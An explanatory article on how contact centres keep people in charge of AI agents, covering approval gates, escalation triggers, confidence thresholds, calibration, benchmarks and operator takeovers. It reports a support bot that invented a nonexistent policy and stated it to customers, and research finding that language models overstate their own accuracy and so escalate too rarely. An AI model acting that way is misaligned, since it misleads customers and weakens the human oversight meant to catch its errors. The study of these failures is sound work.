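# Human oversight of AI decisions in contact centres, including approval before critical actions

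## What AI does in a contact centre and where people can intervene

A contact centre answers large numbers of customers for a business by telephone, email, chat and social media. Some companies run their own and others hire a specialist firm. The older name, "call centre", dates from when nearly all of this work came by telephone. The staff are operators, though companies often call them agents, a word that now also refers to software. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What Customer Service Representatives Do*, their usual duties include reviewing and changing customers' accounts, processing payments, handling complaints, recording each contact, and referring customers to supervisors or more experienced colleagues.

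A request usually passes through five stages: identification, diagnosis, decision, action and record. In an invented example, Ms Varga opens a chat with a travel company and says that it charged her twice for one hotel booking, €240 each time. She wants the second payment refunded to a new bank account because she has closed the old one.

The operator first has to establish that the person typing is Ms Varga. The operator then diagnoses the problem. Two charges of €240 may be a duplicate, two real bookings, or one charge and a temporary hold that the bank will release by itself. The decision is whether the company owes her the money and whether its rules allow payment to an account it has never used before. The action is two entries in the company's systems, a new payout account and a refund. Finally, the operator writes down what happened so that a colleague can pick up the case if she comes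 back.

A mistaken refund costs the company €240, but a mistaken change of payout account can misdirect every later payment. It is also what a thief who had got into her account would ask for. Changing the payout account is therefore a critical action, meaning a step that is costly, hard to reverse or legally significant for the customer. Whether the refund also counts as one depends on where the company sets the threshold.

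### From menus to AI agents

Automation in contact centres is decades old. Telephone menus recognise keypad tones or spoken words, collect a few facts and route the call. Rule-based chatbots do much the same in text, matching the customer's words against a list and returning a prewritten answer. Some of these systems also take payments, but only by following steps that a programmer set in advance. If Ms Varga types "charged twice", such a chatbot might show her an article about billing or put her in the queue for the billing team. When it fails, she usually gets a useless answer or is put in the wrong queue.

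An AI agent is software that talks to customers and can carry out tasks using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, a guide for developers from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a system in which the language model breaks a request into steps, makes a plan, looks things up in the company's documents, and calls the company's APIs, the interfaces through which one program instructs another. For Ms Varga, one call might fetch her payments, another might change the payout account, and a third might issue the refund.

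This makes new kinds of error possible. AWS notes that an AI agent can pick the wrong tool. It can also use the right tool with the wrong values, for instance by refunding the correct amount against the wrong booking. AI agents can often correct themselves by trying again, but AWS points out that repeated attempts may be acceptable for minor tasks and risky when they modify a database. An agent that issues a refund, receives an error message and tries again may pay twice. AWS therefore separates calls that only read data, which can run automatically, from calls that change something, which it thinks a person should confirm. The choice of who confirms in AWS's example is peculiar, as discussed below.

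### Five places where a person can stand

*Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich, 2025) sorts the service products of Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow into six arrangements of people and AI. It relies on public material, mostly the vendors' own pages and documentation, so it is evidence of what the products are designed to do, but offers little on how well they do it. The arrangements range from AI that only assists a person to full automation, in which software predicts from sensor data that a machine will fail, orders the parts and books a technician. Grouping these arrangements by when a person acts gives five points at which someone could intervene in Ms Varga's case.

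**Writing the reply with AI help.** An operator runs the conversation and the software drafts replies. It might summarise the chat, find the refund policy and propose a message. The operator edits and sends the message, and makes the refund herself. Wulf and colleagues treat background assistance and complete drafts as separate arrangements, but the distinction is unclear. They class Microsoft's feature for drafting chat replies as background assistance, although they also write that the AI in that arrangement does not draft full responses.

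**Answering a question from the AI agent.** The AI agent runs the conversation but asks staff for help when it gets stuck on one point. For example, it might ask the billing team whether two bookings under the same name are duplicates. An operator answers and the AI agent carries on, so Ms Varga may never know that anyone helped. The process can also require the AI agent to ask staff a particular question every time, whether or not it is unsure.

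**Taking over.** In a takeover, an operator replaces the AI agent in the live conversation and finishes the case. This often follows an escalation, in which the AI agent refers the case to an operator. The signal or rule behind an escalation, such as low confidence or an angry customer, is called the escalation trigger. A person can also start a takeover. Salesforce sells a screen that shows supervisors live transcripts and flags for the customer's mood. According to Wulf and colleagues, supervisors can use it to transfer a chat to an operator whenever they judge it necessary.

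**Approving an action beforehand.** The AI agent prepares the change of payout account, and an approval gate, a control on the action itself, holds the change until a reviewer approves, edits or rejects it. A reviewer is an operator assigned to this job. She may never communicate with Ms Varga, and she knows only what the screen shows her about the case.

**Auditing afterwards.** Somebody reads the record after the AI agent has completed the case, perhaps because the refund was large or the case was part of a random sample. An audit can reveal that the AI agent keeps mistaking temporary holds for double charges, and the company can then correct the problem for future customers. The audit may come too late for Ms Varga, since money sent to a stranger's account is hard to get back.

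A company can combine these arrangements. It might let the AI agent make small refunds on its own and audit a sample of them, require a person's approval for larger refunds, and send every report of a stolen account to an operator. Wulf and colleagues infer from comparing the arrangements that mandatory approval requires the most attention per item, while escalation leaves the operator undisturbed for long stretches and then requires a short burst of hard work. They did not measure these differences.

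### In the loop and on the loop

The two most common terms for these arrangements are *human in the loop* and *human on the loop*. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the operator is away, a refund waits under the first arrangement but goes out under the second.

The first phrase is at least sixty years old. In *The End of the Loop*, an article on military AI, DiNapoli (2026) finds it in a 1965 review for NASA that divided control systems into those with and those without a human in the loop. The finer distinction between approving and stopping goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Some of this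 work had become unsafe for divers, and computers could not yet do it alone, so the two researchers asked how a person and a computer should share it. Their report gives a scale of ten levels of automation. The lowest three leave the choice with the person. The other seven appear below as reproduced in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), with Ms Varga's refund added.

| Level | What the computer does | Ms Varga's refund |
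|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | The AI agent recommends a refund and an operator makes it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The refund waits for a reviewer |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The refund goes out in ten minutes unless a supervisor stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The refund goes out and a supervisor receives a notice |
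| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The refund sits in a log that someone may open |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The AI agent reports only refunds that it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The refund goes out and no operator hears of it |

The line between in and on the loop runs between levels 5 and 6. On paper this is a small step, yet it reverses the effect of inattention. A distracted reviewer at level 5 delays a correct refund, whereas a distracted supervisor at level 6 lets a wrong one through. (A reviewer at level 5 who clicks "approve" without reading lets it through as well.)

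*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it places human control and automation at opposite ends of a single line, so that more of one means less of the other. The paper argues that designers should seek high levels of both. It also describes a refinement by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, which splits automation into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This split suits a contact centre well, because an AI agent could fetch and compare Ms Varga's payments without supervision but still need approval to move the money. The scale also has no natural place for a takeover, in which control passes back to a person halfway through a case.

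People use "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely, and the differences matter when a company describes its own safeguards. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) uses a strict definition, in which a system with a human in the loop takes no action without a person's approval, and adds that the person needs time to evaluate each recommendation. Wulf and colleagues, who call mandatory approval "human-in-command", use "human in the loop" for an AI agent that finishes every case in which its confidence is high and escalates the rest. Under the strict definition, most of that agent's customers have no human in the loop. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, counts automated credit decisions as on the loop if people can override them afterwards. By that standard, an audit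 of Ms Varga's refund would qualify only if the company could still reverse the payment.

Even with agreed definitions, whether a person is in or on the loop depends on what one takes the loop to be. In DiNapoli's example, a driver who sets adaptive cruise control and steers is in the loop of driving the car, but only on the loop of keeping a distance from the car ahead. Likewise, a reviewer who must approve the new payout account is in the loop for that action, but has no part in the twenty messages before it, in which the AI agent told Ms Varga what the company's policy was. It is therefore safer to say that a person is "in the loop" for a particular action than for a whole system.

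A human on the loop may also provide little oversight in practice. Human Rights Watch's campaign against autonomous weapons helped to spread these terms, and its report *Losing Humanity* (2012) classed some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. The stakes in a refund are far lower, but supervision is similarly limited when a supervisor has more live chats on her screen than she can read.

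### Why the customer's "yes" is not enough

An AI agent often asks the customer to confirm an action before it acts, for example by asking "Shall I refund €240 to the account ending in 7731?" AWS counts this as a human-in-the-loop safeguard. Its example is an HR assistant that employees use to book time off. An employee asks for three days, and the assistant shows the request with buttons to confirm or reject it. In a second version, the employee can edit the request before confirming it, and notices that the leave would have started on a Sunday.

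These checks help catch misunderstandings, but the employee who requests the leave also confirms it, and the example includes no manager. AWS says that in the version that allows editing, neither the confirmation click nor the AI agent stops an employee with five days left from changing the request to 100, so the company's own system has to refuse it.

Customer confirmation shows what the customer wants, while company authorisation means that someone entitled to decide for the company, or a rule that such a person set in advance, permits the action. When Ms Varga answers yes, the company learns that it has understood the amount and the account correctly. It does not learn whether the second charge was a duplicate, whether its policy allows a new account, or even whether this is Ms Varga, since an impostor would also say yes. Conversely, a reviewer can approve a refund that complies with policy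 when the customer wanted to keep both bookings and had only asked about the price. A critical action may well need both confirmation and authorisation, and a vendor's statement that "a human confirms every transaction" does not make clear which of the two is meant.

### Accuracy and ethics as claims to test

Companies and researchers give two main reasons for having a person approve what an AI agent proposes. One is accuracy: in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, a position paper against the rush to full autonomy, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that people can correct a language model's fabrications as they occur and supply context missing from an unclear request. In Ms Varga's case, a reviewer who knows how hotels take deposits might see at once that the "second charge" is a hold.

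The other reason is ethical. It covers fair treatment, care for customers in difficulty, and having someone who answers for the decision. If Ms Varga mentions that she cannot pay her rent until the money arrives, an operator might speed up the payment where an AI agent would quote the standard ten days. Zou and colleagues say that when a person is involved, it is often possible to name that person as the responsible party.

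Both reasons are plausible, but they are often given without evidence. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to the green labels that companies put on polluting products, because it suggests safety without specifying what the human does. The paper cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Together they did worse on tasks that involved making decisions, but better on tasks that involved creating something. When the AI alone outperformed the person alone, adding the person worsened the result. The review covers many kinds of work, so it does not settle the question for refunds, but it gives some reason to expect more from an operator who edits a draft than from a reviewer who says yes or no.

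The accuracy claim is the easier one to test. A company can add proposals it knows to be wrong to the reviewers' queue without telling them, then measure the share they approve, known as the miss rate. It should also count the correct proposals they reject, and compare the outcome with what the AI agent would have done alone. A high miss rate may be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough checking.

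The ethical claim needs other evidence, such as whether customers in hardship actually receive different treatment when a person decides, and whether similar customers receive similar refunds. Accountability is the hardest part to establish. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green's warning that a policy of human oversight can let an institution adopt a flawed algorithm and escape blame for the harm. A contact centre could do the same on a small scale by recording a reviewer's name against every refund. The reviewer is accountable only if she could see the two charges, had time to look at them, and was free to refuse.

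## How an AI system recognises that it needs a person

An operator can correct an AI agent only in the cases that reach her, so the contact centre needs a way to pick those cases out of thousands of chats. It has to catch two kinds of failure. In the first, the AI agent lacks information. For example, only Ms Varga's bank may be able to tell whether the second €240 was a payment or a temporary hold. Software can often detect such a gap because a search returns nothing or a field in the record is empty. In the second, the AI agent is wrong although no information appears to be missing. For example, it mistakes the hold for a second payment and offers the refund in fluent, polite sentences, and no step in the process stops it.

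The second failure affected customers of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, in April 2025. They kept getting logged out when they switched between devices, and some wrote to ask why. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, reports that a bot signing as "Sam" replied that the logouts were expected behaviour under a new login policy, which did not exist. eWeek quotes one email that called a limit of one device per subscription a "core security feature". Co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, he blamed an AI hallucination and a bug in how the software managed sessions. By then, Goldman writes, customers were already reportedly cancelling.

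The case probably began as missing information, since nobody had told the bot about the bug. It became a confident error when the bot filled the gap with a plausible rule. Someone who read the email without knowing Cursor's login rules would have seen nothing odd, so detecting the error required information from outside the email. Checking for a company document that stated the policy might have caught it, as might counting the customers who had reported the same fault that week.

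### What sets off an escalation

Contact centres use seven common escalation triggers, and they often combine several.

| Escalation trigger | What it reads | How it might fire in Ms Varga's chat |
|---|---|---|
| No supporting document | Results of a search in the company's documents | Nothing covers refunds to a new account |
| Low confidence | A score for how likely the answer is to be right | "Duplicate charge" scores only 0.60 |
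| Request outside policy | Rules on what the AI agent may do | The deadline for refunds has passed |
| Change of intent | The topic of each message | She mentions a third charge that she does not recognise |
| Repeated failed turns | A count of turns without progress | The AI agent asks for the booking number a third time |
| Negative sentiment | Wording, or tone of voice on the telephone | "This is a disgrace" |
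| Request for a person | The customer's explicit wish | "Let me talk to someone" |

The document check could miss a case like Cursor's, because a search by similarity returns the closest documents it has, even when none of them answers the question. In *ShopEase*, Tiwari and Kumar (2026) tested six search methods on 2,632 customer queries, sorted into five policy topics and a sixth group called "unknown". The best method put 85.4% of the queries in the right group, and the unknown ones caused most of the errors. If "unknown" means that no policy covers the question, the search did worst on the queries this check is meant to catch.

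A search can also find the right document but rank a wrong one above it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe a customer-service system in live use and test it on 309 past queries. The right help article was among the first 50 results for 97% of queries, but it came first for only 56%, even after a second program had re-sorted the list. A language model that read the candidates chose correctly for 81%. In much of the other 19%, the wrong answer was based on a real document, so it could pass a check for a supporting document.

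To apply policy correctly, an AI agent needs the right facts as well as the right rule. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank whose AI agent has to find the rules in about 700 documents. In one test, a customer claims that the bank has approved all her disputes, although its system lists one as under review. Many AI agents pay out the credits without checking. In another test, a customer asks to dispute a transaction and to raise her credit limit. The bank automatically refuses an increase while a dispute is open, but many agents carry out the requests in the order she made them. The requests in both tests are ordinary, so a trigger that depends only on the request would not bring in a person.

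Customers also change what they want partway through a chat. If the software classifies a chat by its first message, Ms Varga's remark about an unfamiliar third charge stays in the refund process when it should go to the fraud team. Wu and colleagues' system classifies every turn and clears what it has accumulated whenever the topic changes, so that details of one problem do not carry over into the next. The reset may cause another problem, because a customer who moves back and forth between billing and login trouble could restart the count of failed attempts each time.

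That count needs a limit, and the right limit is hard to know. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work by telephone, instructs its simulated callers to hang up after five unhelpful turns in a row, so a trigger set at six turns would never fire for them. But transferring a caller early might skip the step that would have worked. *XYEval* (2026) includes a simulated chat in which a customer cannot send picture messages and says that a person would solve the problem. The AI agent first works through Wi-Fi calling and app permissions, both proper steps in its procedure, and transfers her only after these also fail and she demands a person outright.

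Anger tends to be a late sign that a customer needs a person. In an experiment at Alibaba, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) found that operators were much less able to restore service quality once a monitoring algorithm had detected frustration. Software is also worse at judging feelings than facts. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an AI system that questions customers in difficulty and routes them to help. Automated ratings of its conversations agreed with people's ratings in 76–92% of cases on objective criteria, but in only about 60% on qualities such as empathy and frustration. A customer who cannot pay her rent may also stay polite, which leaves the system no anger to detect.

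A customer's request for a person is the clearest of the seven signals, but it does not show how hard the case is. Some customers immediately ask for a person to handle a refund that the AI agent could make in a minute. Others refuse a transfer they need, and *EVA-Bench* includes callers instructed to decline one.

### Why fixed rules often make the final decision

Wu and colleagues divide the decision to escalate between the language model and ordinary program code, though a company could give all these signals to the model and let it decide alone. Their model reads the conversation and may propose that a person take the case. The code then decides, using stored facts such as how many clarifying questions the AI agent has asked and whether the customer has already requested a person. One keyword in one message is not enough to escalate the case. The model can ask clarifying questions until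 a counter reaches a set limit.

One reason for this design is consistency. Mazza and Levi (2026) report in *SCOPE* that advanced reasoning models reversed a substantial share of their verdicts when given the same policy test again. Program code gives the same output for the same input, and an auditor can see which condition triggered it. A customer may also well persuade a language model to change its verdict, but cannot change a counter's result by arguing.

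Fixed rules still depend on what the model detects. Under a rule such as "escalate after two requests for a person", the count stays at zero if the model does not classify "isn't there anybody there?" as a request. Mazza and Levi reduce this risk by breaking a policy into narrow questions that a small model can answer about one piece of text, with code to combine the answers. For this rule, the model would only have to classify each message as a request or not, and the code would count the requests.

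Little direct evidence shows that the fixed rules escalate the right cases. Wu and colleagues describe their limits as settings rather than experimental findings, and they have not yet labelled enough data to test every type of action. A review after launch rated 89.5% of the new system's sessions as accurate, against 79.0% for the older one. The new system also had better search and a different way of choosing answers, so the gain cannot be credited to its escalation rules.

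### How high to set the confidence threshold

A company that uses a confidence score has to choose the level below which a case goes to an operator. Let *p* be the chance that the AI agent is right, *L* the loss from an error, *h* the cost of an operator's time on the case, and *e* the operator's error rate. If the AI agent answers, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If the operator answers, the company pays *h* and still runs some risk of an error, so the expected cost is *h* + *eL*. The AI agent is the cheaper choice when

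(1 − *p*)*L* < *h* + *eL*

Dividing both sides by *L* and rearranging gives

*p* > 1 − *e* − *h*/*L*

Suppose that an error costs $40, an operator costs $6 per case, and operators get 3% of cases wrong. The threshold is then 1 − 0.03 − 0.15 = 0.82. The AI agent should answer above this threshold and pass the case to an operator below it. At the threshold, both choices cost $7.20 per case.

The threshold varies with the request. If an error about opening hours costs $5, the threshold is negative and the AI agent should always answer. If a payout to the wrong account costs $2,000, the threshold rises to about 0.97. It cannot go higher, however large the loss, because the operator is also wrong 3% of the time. The formula would therefore let an AI agent with a score of 0.98 change payout accounts by itself. Few companies would trust the score that far, which is one reason to require human approval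 above a value limit, whatever the score.

When operators never make mistakes (*e* = 0), the threshold is 1 − *h*/*L*, which is known as Chow's rule. C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines that could reject an input instead of classifying it. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for language models. In the example, it is 0.85. A company that uses this threshold pays for an operator whenever the AI agent's chance of being right is between 0.82 and 0.85, although using an operator in that range costs more on average, in errors and time, than it saves.

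In practice *e* varies with the type of case and its difficulty. An operator might be nearly faultless on hotel deposits and poor on currency conversion, and the cases that reach her are harder than average. If she gets 10% of the escalated cases wrong, the threshold falls to 0.75. *Learning to defer* extends Chow's rule to account for this variation. The developer trains a system on past cases that record both the correct answer and what a person decided, so that it learns where people err as well as where the AI does. The system can then escalate a case because an operator is likely to do better, and keep one that is difficult for both. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju cite Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) for this approach. The drawback for a contact centre is that the training data must include people's decisions on easy cases as well as hard ones, and it goes out of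 date when the staff or the policy changes.

### Why the confidence score has to be honest

The calculation depends on *p*, which the company never observes; it has only the score. Calibration is the match between that score and how often the system is right. If an AI agent marks 1,000 answers 0.90 and 900 of them are right, the score is well calibrated at that level. If only 780 are right, all 1,000 still pass the 0.82 threshold, although their true chance of being right is 0.78. Each answer then costs the company $8.80 on average instead of the $7.20 an operator would have cost, which adds $1,600 over the thousand. The company's dashboard would still show a low escalation rate, which would look like a good result.

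DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in a system's confidence has the same effect as shifting the threshold. If a system always overstates its chance of being right by 12 points, a threshold set at 0.82 will let through answers that are right only 70% of the time. A system that understates its chance of being right sends operators work that it could have done.

They also measured eight language models from four families. The main tasks used records of real decisions, such as whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking or a lender approved a loan. Each model made a prediction, then either acted on it or escalated. In most runs, the prompt included a hint with a known accuracy, for example that a rule of thumb held in 91% of cases. The researchers used these runs to plot a curve for each model, showing how often it escalated at each level of accuracy. They then removed the hint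 and used the curve to infer, from the model's escalation rate, how accurate it was treating its own predictions as being.

The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. The average accuracy implied by their behaviour ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual averages were between 75% and 80%. This measure is indirect because it infers confidence from behaviour and assumes that a model uses its own estimate of its accuracy in the same way as a figure in the prompt. The tasks were single predictions rather than conversations, and most of the models are small or outdated, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a contact centre would find today.

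Good average calibration can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's assumed accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but on individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low (on loans) to 27 points too high (on toxic comments). A contact centre should therefore check calibration separately for refunds, cancellations and account changes. One way is to have operators check a random sample of answers in each band of confidence scores. If answers scored 0.90 turn out to be right 78% of the time, the software can then treat that score as 0.78.

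Second, models differ in how readily they escalate, even with the same information about accuracy. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so when accuracy was 91%. If a company leaves the decision to the model, a routine upgrade could sharply change its operators' workload, which is another argument for fixed rules.

Instructions and training help models decide when to escalate. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as an escalation and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose correctly almost every time after training on worked examples of how to weigh errors against escalations, but its prompt still included the prediction's likely accuracy. Without that figure, the model made up its own, and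 its score fell to about 84%. Language models can evidently learn to do the calculation, but getting a trustworthy estimate of accuracy to use in it is harder.

### Missed and needless escalations

A missed escalation is a case that the AI agent handles itself but should have passed to a person. A needless escalation is a case that it passes to a person but would have handled correctly. With the same scoring method, a higher threshold reduces missed escalations but increases needless ones. Only a better scoring method or better information can reduce both.

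The two errors rarely cost the same. With the figures used above, a needless escalation wastes $7.20, which covers the operator's time and the small chance that she spoils a correct answer. A missed escalation costs $40 where an operator would have cost $7.20, so it wastes $32.80, more than four times as much. An evaluation that reports only overall accuracy doesn't show this difference. Mazza and Levi's benchmark includes an escalation task with a single true-or-false verdict on each of 371 dialogues. The task tests whether software can piece together evidence from several turns, but it counts both kinds of error equally.

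An AI system's escalations can be measured by precision, the share of escalations that were warranted, and recall, the share of warranted cases that the system escalated. *Helping Customers in Distress* reports more than 90% on both for its handoffs. If 50 of 1,000 chats need a person, a system with 90% on both would escalate 45 of them, miss five and escalate another five needlessly. That would be a fine result for billing questions, but it may not be good enough if the five missed customers are victims of fraud in progress.

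A contact centre usually notices needless escalations because operators complain about trivial cases. Missed escalations are easy to overlook, since the record shows a completed chat and the customer may simply leave. To estimate how many it misses, the centre has to audit cases that the AI agent finished alone.

### How benchmarks score a transfer to a person

The tau-bench tests are widely used to evaluate AI agents in customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the AI agent is given tools and a policy to follow. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the original version counts a task as solved if the final database exactly matches the expected state and the agent's messages contain the required information. A needless transfer usually fails because the expected refund or booking never happens. But a missed escalation fails only if it leaves a wrong entry in the database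 or the agent omits required information, so an agent that invented a policy, as Cursor's did, could pass.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an AI agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. This is because some tasks are solved by leaving the database unchanged, such as when a customer should be refused a refund on a non-refundable ticket. An AI agent that immediately transferred every customer to a person would presumably score about the same.

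*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which simulated customers have to change settings on their own phones. It includes tasks that the AI agent cannot solve alone and should transfer to a person. The paper plots these tasks as a separate group but combines them with all the others in its headline score. A few later projects look at transfers more closely. One of them, *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), sorts failures on a small set of telecom tasks by cause and finds one premature transfer, in which the AI agent passed the customer on instead of troubleshooting.

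*MM-tau-p²* (2026) uses a language model as judge and instructs it to accept a transfer only if the case needs an action outside the AI agent's control, not because the agent failed to find a solution. The judge still accepted some transfers in which the agent had tried several steps and had nothing left to try. A company would normally want its AI agent to ask for help at that point, but developers who optimise for the stricter rule may teach agents to keep trying.

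For *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated three domains into Japanese, adapted names and currencies, and repaired faulty tasks. The paper includes results for several models released in 2026. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs, for five of the eighteen models.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.7 | 84.5 | 99.4 |
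| GLM-5.2 | 89.3 | 81.6 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7 | 83.0 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.3 | 77.5 | 84.5 |

In 2025, Barres and colleagues had measured 34% in telecom for GPT-4.1, so progress has been rapid, even allowing for the different language and simulated customer. But these scores are for whole tasks, with no separate figure for transfers. Some older scores may also be unreliable. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid, and that the scoring program left out runs in which the AI agent persistently returned an empty or garbled reply. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.3% on the English airline tasks under the old method and 28.7% once those runs counted as failures.

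Banking is far harder. On the simulated bank that Shi and colleagues built, the best model of early 2026, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of the tasks, and no system solved more than 13.4% of them in all four attempts. *Learning on the Job*, which appeared in July 2026, still cites about 25% as the best published result. When Shi and colleagues gave each AI agent exactly the documents it needed, the best score rose only to 39.7%, so every agent still got most of the tasks wrong. Two of the benchmark's 97 tasks cover the case where the information does not exist and the AI agent should not make it up.

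## How a person takes over a conversation and how well it works

Benchmarks can score an AI agent's decision to transfer a customer, but they include no human operator to take over the conversation. In a contact centre, an operator has to join partway through and work out what the AI agent got wrong, with a customer who may already have explained the problem twice. Vendors have published many descriptions of how to organise these takeovers but few measurements of how well they work. The main exception is a large field experiment at Alibaba in 2024.

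### The steps of a takeover

Suppose the AI agent has told Ms Varga she will get €240 back, then finds no rule about paying it into a new account and escalates the case. The software has to stop the AI agent before anyone else steps in. *The human-in-the-loop (HITL) pattern for voice agents* (Hall, 2026) describes how this works on the telephone with products from LiveKit, which sells tools for building voice agents. The system disconnects the AI agent's audio and plays hold music to the caller. It then phones an operator, and a second AI agent summarises the call for her on a private line. The system then connects the operator to the caller, and both AI agents leave.

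Muting the AI agent stops it from talking, but it may already have sent a refund request to the payment system and still be waiting for an answer. If the operator then makes the refund herself, Ms Varga could get the money twice. Hall recommends giving each action a unique key so that the system ignores repeats. This prevents duplicates when the AI agent retries a request, but not when the operator makes the refund, because hers would normally carry a different key. The software also has to cancel unfinished actions or show them to the operator.

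The case also has to reach the right operator. Ms Varga's belongs with the billing team, unless someone suspects a stolen account. *Helping Customers in Distress* reports that, in tests on invented scenarios, its AI system improved the accuracy of such sorting by up to 30.6% over the company's older system. The customer usually has to queue as well. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025), which draws on experiments with chatbots, advises companies to give customers faster access to an operator after a chatbot fails them. One way would be to count the minutes spent with the AI agent as time in the queue, though customers who had gone straight to the queue would then wait longer.

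The operator then needs to know what has happened so far. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five things to pass on: the original request word for word, a summary of what the AI agent has done and tried, the reason for the escalation, the saved state of the task so work can resume from the same point, and a proposed next step, clearly labelled as a suggestion. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) adds the full chat log and an explanation of what the AI agent was trying to do when it failed. Hall's list is longer and includes the customer's mood and history. None of the three lists the result of the identity check separately, though it matters a great deal when a customer wants to change a payout account.

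| What the operator needs | Ms Varga's case | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The request in the customer's words | "You charged me twice" | The operator works from the AI agent's interpretation |
| The result of the identity check | She entered a code that lets her view bookings | She has to identify herself again, or the operator relies on a check too weak for a new payout account |
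| Actions taken and promises made | The AI agent promised €240 but has paid nothing | The operator contradicts the promise without knowing it, or pays twice |
| The reason for the escalation | No rule covers refunds to a new account | The operator starts the diagnosis again |
| The open question | Whether the second €240 is a payment or a hold | The operator refunds money that the company never took |

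Existing products pass on much of this. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft Copilot Studio transfers the chat history and stored variables, Intercom can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce keeps the whole exchange in one email thread. But the paper points out that none of these examples shows whether the operator understood what she received. The software that misread the case may also write the summary. If the AI agent mistook the temporary hold for a second payment, it would probably write "customer charged twice" in its summary, and an operator in a hurry might refund the customer. She would have to check the payment record to notice the error.

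When an operator takes over without the context of the conversation, customers have to repeat themselves. Hall calls this the most common complaint about transfers but gives no figures. In *How to manage the AI-to-human handoff*, an article published by the software company Freshworks, Tynan (2026) suggests measuring how long operators take to resolve a case after a transfer, since a long time may mean that they lacked context. It may equally mean that the AI agent handled all the easy cases itself and transferred only the harder ones. A more direct measure would be how often operators ask for information the customer has already given.

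*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, the paper by Wang, Zhu and colleagues on the Alibaba experiment, describes a customer who had paid 653 for an order and got only 598 back. The customer gave the AI agent both amounts and a screenshot, but it replied that there was no problem with the refund. An operator took over and asked the customer to confirm the order number, and the customer mentioned the 653 again. The operator then found a service fee that the refund had left out, and paid it back. The takeover succeeded, but the messages included no notice to the customer that a person had taken over.

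Hall recommends that the AI agent announce the transfer and promise that the customer will not have to repeat anything. This only helps if the person taking over receives the context. QUT's *Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury*, a news release from an Australian university, describes research on failed chatbot conversations. The research found that customers may be more likely to turn aggressive if they learn late that a person is available. That is a reason to mention the option early, even if most customers never use it.

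The operator now finishes the case, and products differ on whether the AI agent can come back. Alibaba Cloud's *Transferring a call to a human agent* describes a handover after which the AI agent cannot return. LiveKit's software lets the operator leave and the AI agent resume for routine steps, such as sending a summary. This saves her time, but the AI agent has to be given her decision. Otherwise, if she refused the refund, it might carry on with its old plan and promise Ms Varga the money again.

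Finally, the company can use the correction to improve the AI agent. Hall says that every intervention produces training data, and sketches a contact centre in which escalations fall from 30% of calls to 5% in six months, but he offers no data to support this. Operators also make mistakes, a problem named in the title of *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a paper on training support agents. It helps to record why the AI agent failed as well as what the operator wrote. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a set of rules for how people and AI agents share work, has an AI agent that declines to answer name a category, such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies. If many cases fall into one category, the company can look for a missing document or an unclear rule.

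### Asking an operator without a transfer

An operator can also help without the customer knowing. In one version, documented by the contact-centre software vendor ASAPP, a company using the software specifies in advance when the AI agent should ask for help. In those cases, the AI agent writes a question, and the software puts it in a separate queue. The operator who picks it up sees the transcript, a summary and, if the customer has logged in, the customer's details. She can answer, ask for more information or transfer the chat to a live operator. If she answers, the AI agent uses her answer to continue the conversation.

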